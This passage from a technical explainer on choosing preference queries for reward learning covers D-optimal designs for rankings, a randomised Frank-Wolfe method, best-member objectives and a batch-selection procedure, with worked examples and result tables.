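They also tried feature queries, in which the person sets the weights of a few features while the program fixes the rest. These worked well even with one adjustable weight, but choosing them takes more computation. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), dropped feature queries because of performance issues and kept only the choices among reward functions.

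### D-optimal design for rankings

Another approach is to plan all the queries before anyone answers. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) assume a fixed collection of lists, such as five answers to each of 2,000 questions put to a chatbot. Their program calculates how often to ask people to rank each list.

For a list S, let F_S be the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs in the list, where z is the feature difference between the two options. If π(S) is the share of queries that go to list S, the program chooses the shares to maximise

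log det V, where V = sum over all lists of π(S) F_S.

This is the log-determinant criterion for comparisons, applied to whole lists instead of pairs. When all K options in a list are tied, the Fisher information is F_S/K² for a choice and F_S(K − H)/(K(K − 1)) for a ranking, with H as before. These differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't change the best shares, so the same design works for both kinds of query.

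Mukherjee and colleagues extend a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to prove two useful facts. First, the design that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest remaining uncertainty about any list, measured by

trace(V⁻¹F_S).

At the optimum, the largest of these values equals the number of features, d. At most d(d + 1)/2 lists need any queries, or 666 with 36 features, however many lists there are.

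Random selection can do much worse if only one list in 2,000 provides any information about some feature. It would pick that list once in 2,000 queries on average, while the design uses it for a substantial share of the queries.

In simulations averaged over 100 runs, the design ordered the options more accurately than random selection, clustering and two other methods. The table shows how many rankings it needed to match the lowest error of the closest competitor.

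| Data | Options per list | Competitor | D-optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic, chatbot answers | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

The researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the real preferences and used it to simulate the answers, so the simulated people followed exactly the model that the program assumed, with only 36 or 100 features. The savings would probably be smaller with real people.

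### Why the design ignores predicted answers

The design leaves out the answer probabilities, so it doesn't give less weight to questions with an obvious answer. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether estimating these probabilities would help. They used the original design for the first part of the 500 comparisons, then estimated θ and used the estimate to design the rest.

| Comparisons before estimating θ | Largest prediction error | Ranking error |
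|---|---|---|
| Never estimated | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| 200 | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| 300 | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| True θ known from the start | 9.2 | 0.092 |

The last row shows that knowing the answer probabilities helps. But an estimate of 36 weights from 100 comparisons is so poor that relying on it did more harm than good. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the simpler design is better. Information gain is a compromise because it averages over the belief instead of relying on a single estimate, but this experiment didn't include it.

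Ignoring the answers is riskier for choice queries than for rankings. An option far from the others adds a large z to every pair it belongs to, so the design tends to include it. If everyone likes that option best, they will all choose it, and the query will reveal little about the other options, as happened with option C.

### The randomised Frank-Wolfe method

Mukherjee and colleagues needed about 50 seconds to compute a design for 800 lists, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lists. At that rate, a design for all sets of four from 100 options would take nearly three days. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criterion practical when the program forms the sets itself.

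They use the Frank-Wolfe method, which improves a design by moving some of its queries to one set at a time. The randomised version works as follows.

1. Start with all the queries on one random set, and add a small constant to the diagonal of V so that it has an inverse.
2. For each pair of options, calculate zᵀV⁻¹z, which measures how uncertain the design still leaves the difference between their rewards.
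3. Draw up to 100,000 random sets of K options. Score each set by adding up the values for its pairs, and take the set with the highest score.
4. Find the share α of queries that raises log det V most when moved to this set, and multiply all the existing shares by 1 − α.
5. Update V⁻¹ and return to step 2.

For example, suppose there are two features and V is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the design has covered the first feature better. The options (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) differ only in that feature, and the set scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. The options (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are closer together on average, but the set scores 0.25 + 1 + 1.25 = 2.5 because they also differ in the second feature.

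Step 2 makes the method fast. With 100 options there are only 4,950 pairs, and scoring a set of four means adding up six stored numbers. Each round adds at most one new set, so 200 rounds produce at most 201 sets to ask about. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz result that no set scores above d at the optimum also provides a rough stopping test. The test is rough because the random draw in step 3 may have missed the highest-scoring set.

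The method is guaranteed to reach the best design eventually, but the proof allows for very slow progress because it assumes that a round achieves nothing unless the draw contains the highest-scoring set. For sets of ten, this assumption multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by about 170 million. In practice, the method converged after 200 rounds on one dataset and 1,500 on another, presumably because many sets were nearly as good as the best.

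Thekumparampil and colleagues first tested the method with simulated rankings of two, three or four options. They used two search datasets with 100 passages for one question, and 30,000 Nectar questions with seven answers each. Over 100 runs, the method ordered the options better than random selection and two clustering methods. One clustering method, DBSCAN, was never better than random selection, and the other failed on Nectar because it needed terabytes of memory.

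With sets of three, 1,000 rounds took 27 minutes. About 100 rounds were usually enough, and those took under three minutes. DBSCAN took between 37 seconds and 57 minutes, depending on a distance setting that the researchers had to tune.

They then replaced the simulated answers with the complete rankings that came with the two search datasets, and tried larger sets. The clustering methods couldn't handle this many sets, so the only competitor was random selection, which the method beat at every size. Both improved as K grew. But the rankings contained no noise from one query to the next, and a ranking of ten counted as one query, the same as a comparison. The tests support using the method to search huge numbers of sets, but they don't compare it with selection by information gain.

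### Choosing the set with the best member

Sometimes the aim is to find a good option, not to learn θ. Viappiani and Boutilier proposed an objective for this case in 2010: choose the set whose best member, after the answer, has the highest expected value. For a set S, that is

average over answers k of the largest E[R(x) | k] among the options x in S.

If the person never makes mistakes, this is simply the average reward of the person's favourite in the set.

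Suppose the coffee robot can put the cup down on the left or the right, and can take a short route past the laptop or a long one around it. Half of people want the cup on the left and half on the right, and getting the side they want is worth 1 to them. The short route is worth 3 to 80% of people and −7 to the other 20%. The long route is worth 0 to everyone. Preferences about the side and the route are independent. The robot may show a person two options, and the person always chooses the one they prefer.

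| Options shown | Information gain in bits | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None, always short route | 0 | 1.5 |
| Short route, left or right | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Left side, short or long route | 0.72 | 2.9 |

The question about the side has higher information gain because its answer is harder to predict, but asking about the route is better for the person because a wrong guess about the route has much worse consequences.

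Good sets are also easier to find with this objective. If people make no mistakes, adding an option never lowers the average reward of the favourite, and adding it to a set raises that average by no more than adding it to part of the set would. Stepwise selection therefore has the 63% guarantee, provided that the zero point for rewards is low enough that none is negative. In the earlier example, it would show the fast routes E and F, which are the ones people want.

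In this case, restricting the final decision to the options shown doesn't lower the best achievable expected reward. For any query, we can replace each option with the one in the whole pool that would be best if the person chose that option. Showing the new set gives at least as high an expected reward as asking the original query and then choosing from the whole pool, because the person picks the best member of the new set directly. With noisy answers, neither result is guaranteed. If the only option shown is worth 1, the person gets 1. With β = 1, adding an option worth 0 lowers the average reward of their pick to 0.73.

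The best-member objective suits a system that will choose from the current pool and then stop, such as one that recommends a flight. Information gain is better if the system will use θ for options it hasn't seen. Alice's choice between the $6 and $8 flights doesn't help with today's purchase, since the $7 flight is better than both, but it prevents a mistake on the next trip. Training a chatbot with a reward model is closer to the second case, because the chatbot will write answers that weren't in the pool.

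### A procedure for batches

A batch of multi-option queries needs a search over sets and then a search over combinations of sets. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure, but the methods described so far fit together. For ten choice queries with four options each from a pool of 100, a program could proceed like this:

1. Build about 2,000 candidate queries. Stepwise selection can supply 100, one starting from each option, for 29,400 evaluations. Random sets supply the rest and offer some protection against the stepwise trap.
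2. Score each query as a unit, using the probabilities of its four possible answers, and keep the best 200. If queries differ in size, divide each gain by the expected response time.
3. Add queries to the batch one at a time by the joint gain they add, minus a penalty for every option already used in the batch.
4. Try replacing single options in the finished batch, and keep a change if the penalised joint gain rises. Stop after a fixed time.
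5. Score the final batch again with new posterior samples, and compare it with several random batches. This guards against a search that has mostly found errors in the scores.

The same procedure works for rankings, but exact joint scoring is limited to two queries instead of six, because three rankings of four options have 13,824 joint answers. For larger batches, the program can sample the joint answers or, if the batch is very large, use the log-determinant formula.

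The penalty in step 3 is needed because the same extreme options tend to appear in many high-scoring sets. If a person misjudges one of these options, perhaps because the video is unclear, the misjudgment affects every answer that involves that option. The answers are then no longer independent given θ, so the usual joint gain is wrong.

A more careful alternative is to give each option its own unknown error in the reward model. Suppose two near-tied comparisons measure the same trade-off, the belief about it has a variance of 4, and each option's error has a variance of 1. In the normal approximation, the joint gain is 0.61 bits with four different options, 0.55 if the comparisons share an option on the same side of the trade-off, and 0.69 if the shared option is on opposite sides, because its error partly cancels. A fixed penalty treats both kinds of repeat the same, so it should be small,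 perhaps a few hundredths of a bit per repeated option. With 40 places to fill and 100 trajectories available, the program can usually avoid most repeats with little loss of information.
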